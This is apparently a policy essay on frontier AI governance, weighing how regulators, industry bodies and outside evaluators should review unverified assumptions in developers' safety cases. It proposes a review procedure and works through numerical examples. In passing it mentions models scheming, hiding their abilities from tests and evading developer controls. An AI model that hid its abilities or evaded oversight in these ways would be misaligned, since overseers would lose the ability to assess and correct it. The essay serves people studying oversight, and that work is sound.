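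A company may not operate an offshore oil or gas installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. HSE, which is part of the offshore regulator, assesses whether the measures in the safety case would be likely to satisfy the law if the company carried them out. Acceptance doesn't guarantee safety, and the company remains responsible for it. Once the safety case is accepted, the company must follow the arrangements it described, so a promise to inspect a valve every month becomes a legal duty. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator penalise a developer that promised monthly capability tests and didn't run them.

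Neither system could keep up with frontier AI at its present pace. British regulators assessed the EPR for more than five years, many times the interval between Anthropic's risk reports. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Such evidence is hard to produce when the accidents are rare.

### What the law says now

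The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can demonstrate compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society organisations and others. Such broad participation is rare in writing rules for frontier AI.

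The code leaves the central decision, whether a risk is acceptable, to the developer, who sets and justifies the criteria and judges whether the model meets them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers this decision in a section headed "Systemic risk acceptance determination".

The European code comes closer to addressing unverified assumptions than any other law or code now in place. It requires the developer to include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. The developer must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which is close to requiring a list of the assumptions the justification depends on. But the code doesn't set the size of the margin or the amount of evidence an assumption needs.

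The developer sends its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw it. A European official can challenge an assumption, but only after the developer has decided to rely on it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, gives developers similar freedom. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set risk thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that this approach is meant to collect evidence for later policies without locking in bad rules too early. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it empowers government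 bodies to verify what the companies claim.

SB 53 has no rule about which assumptions are acceptable. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knowingly presents an untested assumption as fact might therefore break the law, but one that openly calls it an assumption would not. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, so the state could perhaps encourage developers to list the assumptions their safety arguments depend on without passing another law.

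SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, which both take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by The Paypers. The legislature's original bill would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final agreement with the governor dropped the ban. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

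| | Who sets the acceptance criteria | Who checks | Unverified assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer | The AI Office, often with outside evaluators | Partly addressed, through safety margins and the conditions for the justification |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | State authorities | No specific duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | State authorities | Not among the main duties |
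| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | State authorities, and independent auditors from 2028 | Not among the main duties |

A developer could meet such requirements without making its models safe enough. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

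The United States has no equivalent federal law. A June 2026 executive order directs officials to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers choose whether to take part.

The White House then decided not to publish the framework for vetting models, so only selected companies know what it contains (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller AI companies complained (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), and in September advocates asked the president to release the framework (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The government has good reason not to publish test questions about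 hacking, since developers could train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the level of risk it considers acceptable.

Participation may not be fully voluntary. *House AI Kill Switch Bill Unveiled* mentions White House "clampdowns" on models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. If officials can hold back a model under undisclosed criteria, the public cannot tell which assumptions the officials accepted or rejected.

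In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits. The companies will write the standards themselves, and may hire their auditors a month before they have them in place.

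### The proposals of 2026

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that by September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

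Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The earlier bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was narrower. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government would also have to prove its case in court, according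 to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document from November that names no issuing organisation, would give the federal government a much larger role. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. They would publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to models and facilities.

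By early December, Congress also had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who sets the standards and who does the testing.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can block a model |
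|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry body | The same body, by testing models | Not settled |
| Amodei's outline | Congress | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government, including during training |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress sets the threshold for intervention | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The government, through a court |
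| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies and laboratories | Federal examiners inside companies | No explicit power |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | The federal government | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly developers, as it has no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government |

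These proposals differ most in what happens when nobody knows whether an assumption is true. Suppose a developer assumes that its safeguards will stop a new kind of cyberattack, and the evidence is too thin to prove or disprove this. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, the developer would have to wait until it could convince the regulator. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show in court that the danger is imminent. It couldn't do that on such thin evidence, so the model would stay on the market. A court case would therefore protect the public better from known dangers than from unverified assumptions.

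In September, senators considered another option, a draft bill that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That is close to asking for a safety case. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

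Examiners who assign a model to one of the unsigned document's hazard levels have to assume that their tests brought out its full abilities. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention can set precautions for a known pathogen because scientists can identify it. The document has no rule for cases where examiners can't tell whether their tests were adequate. They could assign the model to the higher level until there is better evidence, which would give developers a reason to produce it.

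Outsiders other than evaluators have little part in these proposals. The unsigned document lists defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies among those that would set the levels, but no users, unions or residents' groups. The other proposals aren't known to reserve seats for them either. Many civil society organisations are asking for government standards rather than seats. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they urged Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits.

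### Do officials know enough?

Few officials have trained a frontier model, and the people who have can earn far more in industry. Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that even OpenAI's plan for federal regulation relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. A regulator without its own experts might accept whatever a developer says, as the FAA accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

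Money would help. A June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The draft would also have let CAISI collect fees from developers and pay critical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows.

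The regulator may need quite few reviewers. If six developers each submitted four safety cases a year, and each review took four person-months (the time outside reviewers spent on Google DeepMind's scheming safety case), it would need eight full-time reviewers. If a thorough review took five times as long, it would need 40. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $20 million a year, a fifth of the proposed budget. The regulator would have more trouble finding 40 suitable people than paying them.

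Writing an acceptance rule takes less inside knowledge than applying one. Officials need to know enough to ask what would happen if an assumption failed and whether anyone has tested it. They can hire evaluators for the technical details.

### How quickly do rules age?

A detailed rule can be obsolete before it takes effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. A precise number can quickly lose its justification, as Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer did, and a company can rewrite its policy much faster than Congress can amend a law.

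This objection is strong against a law that lists specific tests, but much weaker against one that specifies who decides, what the developer must disclose and who bears the burden of proof, because none of those depends on the current technology. The regulator could put the details in guidance and revise them every year. It could also give each detailed rule an expiry date, so that an outdated rule lapses unless someone defends it. To avoid a gap when a rule lapses, the developer should have to seek approval case by case until a new rule is ready.

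Waiting until the science has settled is the opposite mistake. Every current law leaves the acceptance criteria to developers, so developers would keep setting them during the delay.

### Would large companies write the rules for themselves?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term covers two dangers, that large companies could support strict rules smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or that they could use their influence to get weak rules for everyone.

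The danger to small rivals is real, but lawmakers can reduce it. The New York law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's main duties have the same limit. A start-up below that limit doesn't have to hire auditors or write a safety framework, though it might hesitate to grow past it. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of inconsistent state laws is costly and confusing. A single federal law could solve that, but the largest companies would gain the most if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced.

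The more serious worry is that the rules for accepting assumptions will be weak. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it. Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft as weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because that wording was "not precise enough".

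Companies also influence rules because they employ many of the experts. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another writer worked for the California Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports under SB 53. These ties show how small the field is, though they don't mean the report is biased. Requiring officials to wait before joining a company they regulated would help, but in such a small field it would also make recruitment harder.

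Publishing the reasons for each decision is a better protection. If a regulator accepts an untested assumption, it should name the assumption, describe the evidence and say when the permission expires. Outsiders could then compare how it treats different companies. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits themselves.

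### Would an industry body do better?

An industry body would have better access to experts than most regulators, and it could change its rules without waiting for a legislature. But its members would still have to agree, and a company with a weak safety case could delay a stricter standard. The objection that rules quickly become outdated therefore applies to an industry body too, though less strongly.

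Capture is a greater danger for an industry body than for a regulator, because the companies that have to obey the rules also help write them. FINRA's structure limits this danger. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it and must approve most changes to its rules. FINRA's board includes members from outside the industry. Most brokers that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end their business. An AI standards body would need a comparable public authority behind it to work like FINRA.

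American nuclear companies tried something closer to self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports privately to their owners. Peer pressure from the institute worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania once a regulator had shown that it would close the plant. As Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the institute had repeatedly criticised the plant's management without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board for change, and top executives soon left.

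Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk has suggested AI companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals would know where to look for weaknesses, but they might also exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, or go easy on each other hoping for the same treatment.

An industry body also has no authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. It could sensibly write the technical part of an acceptance rule, such as how to measure a model's improvement after release or how often to test a monitoring system. If it also set the tolerable chance of a mass-casualty event, companies would jointly make a decision for everyone that each company now makes alone.

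### Licensing the evaluators

Several of the proposals rely on private evaluators, so it matters who can become one. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger that the bill covers would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

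The July version of the FRONTIER Act went further. The government would license and oversee verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to retain one for continuous assessment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Licensing gives the government a sanction that registration does not, because the government can refuse or withdraw a licence. The bill would also have required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the evaluators remained independent of the companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

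Official recognition alone doesn't keep evaluators honest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC officially recognised the main credit rating agencies, but the agencies earned their fees from the companies whose securities they rated. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a fund that all developers contribute to.

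Even an honest evaluator needs to know what counts as acceptable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without measurement standards, a duty to fix faults and a clear allocation of responsibility. The July bill required the verification organisation to judge whether a developer's precautions achieved "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation. The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so a private organisation working for the developer could end up deciding how much risk to human life is acceptable.

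## How could outsiders take part without stalling the decision or leaking secrets?

A developer that lets outsiders into its decisions about assumptions risks delays, leaks and confusion over who is responsible. A written procedure can reduce these risks, whoever writes the acceptance rule. The procedure proposed below has nine parts. AI companies or older industries already use most of them, but nobody has tested the combination.

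### From register to appeal

The developer starts with a register that lists every unverified assumption in its safety case, along with the claim that depends on it and the evidence so far. Google DeepMind's list of key assumptions for Gemini 4 Argon is a partial public version, and METR's checklist for Anthropic served a similar purpose in private. If the register carries over from one model to the next, outsiders can see when the developer drops an assumption.

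The developer then sorts the register by consequences and testability, so that reviewers spend their time on the entries that matter most. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* offers one way to judge consequences, using three questions borrowed from the car industry: how severe the harm could be, how exposed people would be to it, and whether anyone could control it. Testability matters because a review is a poor substitute for a test the developer could run.

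| | Existing methods can test it | No existing method can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure would not defeat the safety case | Record it | Record it |
| Failure would defeat the safety case | Test it first, or rely on it briefly until the results arrive | Full procedure |

The developer does the first sorting, but an external evaluator can move an assumption into a stricter category.

Next, the developer notifies the people entitled to respond. Similarly, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires American federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. For a safety case, evaluators would get the evidence, customers would get the assumptions about their own use, and everyone else would get a public summary.

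The outside reviewers and the developer each work to a deadline. If the reviewers miss theirs, the developer can decide without them but has to record that nobody outside reviewed the assumption. If the developer doesn't answer an objection in time, it has to stop relying on the assumption. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs contain a similar default, an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a serious alert.

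Before the deadline, an outsider writes the best available argument that the assumption is false. This combines OpenAI's dissent report, which a colleague writes, with the counter-cases outsiders wrote about Google DeepMind's safety case. The decision-maker then answers each significant objection in writing and explains why any remaining doubt is acceptable, as the DeepMind reviewers wanted.

Every acceptance has an expiry date. The same reviewers recommend asking how long a safety case is valid and why. Google had assumed that if Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below an alert threshold, any model developed before the next regular test would stay below the critical level. The reviewers pointed out that developers deliberately improve some of the relevant abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because those abilities make products more useful. They therefore wanted the safety case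 to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The developer can also use those observations to decide when to reopen a decision before it expires. OpenAI's guidelines reportedly already call for a plan to pause training when a new problem may undermine the safety case. METR promised in May to review Anthropic's report again if the company made unexpected changes that affected METR's opinion.

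Finally, a reviewer or developer could appeal if they believe the decision broke the rule or ignored an objection. The citizens' groups at Oyster Creek could take their case from the licensing board to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and then to a federal court. An appeal over a safety case should be much narrower and faster. The appeal body would check whether the decision-maker followed the rule and answered the objections, without repeating the whole technical review.

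### The one-year buffer

The example below uses the buffer for improvements in tools and prompting to show how the parts work together. The numbers are invented. In this example a regulator has written the rule, but an industry body could use the same steps.

A developer measures its model with a test on which 100 marks the dangerous level. The model scores 70. The developer's last three models gained 12, 16 and 20 points in the year after release. The developer forecasts that the new model will gain another 20 points, reaching 90 after a year.

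Under the regulator's rule, a developer can rely on such a forecast for six months at a time if it repeats the test every month. The highest estimate from any qualified reviewer must also be at least 10 points below the dangerous level.

The developer enters the forecast in its register eight weeks before the planned release. The safety case depends on the forecast, and no test can settle what programmers will build next year, so it goes through the full procedure. Reviewers have 21 days to object, the developer has seven days to reply, and the decision-maker has another seven to decide. This takes five weeks, which leaves three for extra tests, including a repeat on the finished model.

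An external evaluator tries its own tools and gets a score of 76, so more than a quarter of the forecast improvement has happened before release. It also notices that each model gained four points more than the one before, which suggests a gain of 24 points this time. The model would then reach the dangerous level of 100 after a year.

The developer accepts the new score but replies that three earlier models are too few to establish a trend. The decision-maker can accept the forecast for six months without settling this argument, because even on the evaluator's estimate of two points a month, the model would reach 88 by then, leaving a margin of 12. If the rule had allowed a full year, that estimate would have left no margin.

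| Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| Who sets the rule? | The regulator, after consulting developers, users and the public |
| Who supplies evidence? | The developer provides scores and past gains, the evaluator provides its own tests, and customers report which tools they use |
| Who may object? | The evaluator, after seeing the full evidence, and anyone else on the basis of the public summary |
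| Who decides? | One named executive at the developer, within the rule |
| Who hears an appeal? | A panel that the regulator appoints |
| What reopens the decision? | A score above 90, a rise of more than four points in a month, or credible evidence of a new tool that makes the model much more capable |

In the fourth month, when the evaluator's forecast implies a score of 84, a customer reports that a free new tool lets the model finish tasks it used to fail. The evaluator tests the model with the tool and gets 92. The acceptance lapses two months early. The developer has to block the tool, restrict access to the model or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the buffer. If other people can run the model on their own computers, the developer can't do any of these things, so the rule should not let the developer rely on reopening the decision.

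### Should one reviewer be able to block an assumption?

If several reviewers had a formal vote, the voting rule would matter a lot. In this example, five reviewers work independently. Each catches a false assumption 40% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound one 5% of the time.

If any one of the five can veto an assumption, a false one gets through only when all five miss it, so they catch 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, of false assumptions. They also block 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of sound ones, because one mistaken objection is enough. If at least three must object to block an assumption, they catch only 32% of the false ones and block 0.1% of the sound ones.

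The next table applies these rates to the earlier example of 1,000 assumptions, of which 50 are false.

| What it takes to block an assumption | False ones blocked, out of 50 | Sound ones blocked, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One objection | 46 (92%) | 215 (23%) |
| Two objections | 33 (66%) | 21 (2.3%) |
| Three objections, a majority | 16 (32%) | 1 (0.1%) |

A majority vote catches fewer false assumptions than one reviewer alone, because each reviewer misses a false assumption more often than not. Majority rule suits reviewers who are usually right about both false and sound assumptions. Letting any single reviewer veto an assumption catches far more false ones, but it blocks over four sound assumptions for every false one.

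The procedure above avoids this choice by letting one objection require an answer without permanently blocking the assumption. Suppose the developer's answers resolve 90% of the mistaken objections but also talk reviewers out of 10% of the correct ones. The procedure then blocks about 42 of the false assumptions, nine more than the two-objection rule, and 21 of the sound ones, the same as that rule. This advantage disappears if the developer talks reviewers out of more than about 28% of their correct objections, which could happen if the reviewers depend on the company for information or money.

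All these figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but real reviewers often read the same research and use the same tests. Suppose half of the false assumptions are of a kind that none of the five reviewers can recognise, such as an undiscovered way for a model to hide its abilities. Each reviewer catches 80% of the other half, and so still catches 40% overall. If one veto is enough to reject an assumption, the five together catch about 50% of the false ones, not 92%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

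A majority would catch 47% in this case, nearly as many as a single veto. So when reviewers share blind spots, choosing reviewers with different backgrounds matters more than choosing the voting rule. A specialist in industrial accidents or a customer who knows how people use the model may add more than a fifth machine learning researcher would.

How reviewers work also affects their independence. The DeepMind reviewers read the safety case separately before discussing it, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also recommends identifying the weakest parts of the argument before reading the developer's opinion about them. Both steps take little effort, but they can't remove a blind spot that everyone had from the start.

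The calculation applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether the model will stay below a score of 100. If a panel votes on how many deaths would justify a six-month delay, there is no error for a reviewer to catch, so a majority vote is easier to defend.

### Showing secrets to some people

Controlled disclosure means showing confidential evidence to chosen outsiders under agreed restrictions. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that developers who withhold evidence say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. They think reviewers need more access when the decision is more dangerous.

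Anthropic has said that it gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything that bears on safety. This may add little risk of a leak. Anthropic has promised its unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, so giving it to METR's team of six adds at most 3% to the number of readers. But outsiders may also work with competitors, so developers need rules about conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

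OpenAI's programme admits four organisations, including Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study several models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use, and read safety case documentation. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

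OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. This is a serious restriction, because some of the worst risks may arise before a model is released. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so at least one body outside management will see the parts withheld from the public.

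Apollo Research has a similar agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An assumption register could use this method, with the developer either confirming each factual entry or publicly declining to.

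These conditions still limit what evaluators can learn. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

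Employees need clear rules too. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, argue that unclear rules about working with outsiders make their former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledge that there are other versions of the events. Whatever the reason for their dismissal, an employee who sees a false entry in the register should know whom to tell and what evidence to include.

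### Checking redactions and public summaries

A developer can redact so much that the public has to take the evaluator's conclusion on trust. This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it redacted might help rival companies move faster.

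That is a legitimate reason, and METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't judge whether it supports the conclusion, which matters because METR said much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A public summary can also sound more certain than the private document behind it. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version added that the overall speed-up might plausibly be more than twofold. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

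The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out a doubt about whether the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that they had. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

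Someone outside the company should therefore compare the full and public versions before publication. This reviewer would check whether each redaction protects a real secret and whether the public version gives the same impression of the risk and uncertainty as the full one. METR can already comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions are justified. A reviewer could also have the power to overrule redactions, as a judge can read a disputed document in private and then order its release, but no AI developer discussed here has agreed to that.

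Outside reviews can be published without heavy redaction. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another section of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. That review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. METR also said that the redactions in its broader study of four companies hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

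A public entry for the buffer could be short. It could state that the developer assumes better tools will not make the model dangerous within six months, that an evaluator expected faster improvement, and that the developer accepted the forecast with monthly tests. It would also include the expiry date and the reasons for the decision. An attacker couldn't learn from it how to get past a safeguard, nor could a competitor learn how to train a model.

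In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects more broadly to relying on evaluators with private access. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while depending on opaque judgement. The science of loss-of-control risk is very young, and companies rarely make claims that an auditor could simply verify. If only a few evaluators see the evidence, other researchers can't find mistakes in their methods or learn from them.

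This is a good reason not to substitute controlled disclosure for publication. A developer should publish evidence by default and give each redaction an expiry date. Details of a training method may be worth hiding for a year but not for ten. Instructions for making a weapon may need to stay secret permanently, so the expiry date should trigger a review rather than automatic release.

Evaluators sometimes have to delay publication as well. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a weak forecast, which publication doesn't make more dangerous. In either case the delay needs a fixed limit, or the developer could postpone publication by postponing the repair.

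### Saving time

Sorting the assumptions first could save the most time. Suppose a safety case has 60 unverified assumptions and a reviewer needs two weeks for each, for a total of 120 person-weeks. If 40 are minor and existing methods can test another 14, only six need the full procedure. Those six take 12 person-weeks, so four reviewers could finish within the 21 days allowed in the buffer example.

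That estimate is optimistic for a whole safety case. One round of review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case took about four person-months, and the reviewers didn't know whether a quicker cycle was possible. But they had so little access to the system that they had to put together their own description of it. METR, which had more access, drafted its review of Anthropic's sabotage report in two weeks.

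Reviewers can also start earlier, while a model is still in training, so that they don't need three weeks to learn how it works when the developer wants to release it. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on models during training and internal use. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

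An evaluator who gets involved early and helps to design a safeguard may struggle to criticise it later. To avoid this, one group could advise during training and another could write the counter-argument, but there may not be enough qualified people for both.

A standing panel would avoid the delay of finding reviewers for each case. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission draws its licensing boards from a permanent panel of lawyers and technical experts. An AI panel could have 20 members who have already passed security checks, declared their interests and signed confidentiality agreements. These steps take time when a company arranges them for each review. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee before the pilot, which was due to start about three weeks after Transluce announced it.

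Members would meet the same companies repeatedly, so they might become too friendly with them or lose interest. Fixed terms would help, as would having someone other than the developer assign members to cases. Adding one newcomer for each case would also make it less likely that the whole group misses the same thing.

### Keeping one person responsible

In the buffer example, five groups influence the outcome, but only one executive can approve the assumption. The evaluator can require an answer, and the appeal panel can cancel an approval or send it back, but neither can order the developer to rely on an assumption that its executive has rejected. So if the model causes harm, the executive can't claim that a committee made the decision.

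The other participants are responsible for their own work. An evaluator that claims to have read the evidence should have read it, which QinetiQ had not done in the Nimrod case. The regulator has to defend the rule, and if the executive correctly followed a bad rule, whoever wrote it shares the blame.

The DeepMind reviewers want organisations to write their own safety cases and take responsibility for them, within a "no-blame safety culture". Naming an executive is compatible with this if the executive answers for the decision and nobody is punished for reporting a doubt, even a mistaken one. Otherwise employees would have a reason to keep assumptions out of the register.

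### Would the procedure only produce a stamp of approval?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues against making AI development wait for auditors to accept a safety case. Several of the article's objections also apply to this procedure.

One concern is that auditors would judge complicated safety cases without clear principles and might favour some companies. Published reasons would make favouritism easier to detect but would not prevent it. Outsiders could see whether one developer received six months for a forecast and another received twelve.

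Westover also worries that a developer might have to stop for too long, which could delay benefits or let an adversary overtake it. Deadlines limit how long a review takes, but a refusal can outlast them. If nobody can test an assumption and its failure could kill thousands of people, a refusal might last for years unless the developer finds a safeguard that makes the assumption unnecessary. The rule-writers have to weigh the harm from such a delay when they decide how much doubt to tolerate.

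Another objection is that the procedure may come too late if it applies only at release. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous release to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Poor security could also let someone steal a company's discoveries before it releases anything. It would help to apply the procedure to training runs and include assumptions about security in the register, but the procedure would still cover only dangers that somebody had put into a safety case.

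The hardest objection to answer is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, a developer could complete all nine steps, give superficial reasons for accepting every assumption, and carry on as before with a record that looks official. No procedure can supply the missing science, but outsiders could see this pattern if the developer published how many assumptions it refused and how many accepted ones later proved false. If it refused none in two years, outsiders would have good reason to think the reviews were only a formality.

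### What developers have tried

| Part | Use in frontier AI so far |
|---|---|
| Register | Partial: Google DeepMind has published key assumptions, and METR has used a private checklist |
| Sorting by consequence and testability | No known use as a formal step |
| Notice | Partial: developers give evidence to evaluators they choose or approve |
| Deadline | Partial: Anthropic asks external reviewers to publish within 30 days |
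| Written counter-argument | Yes: outsiders have written counter-cases, and OpenAI's guidelines call for internal dissent reports |
| Reasoned decision | Partial: Anthropic publishes its reasoning but has no general duty to answer each objection |
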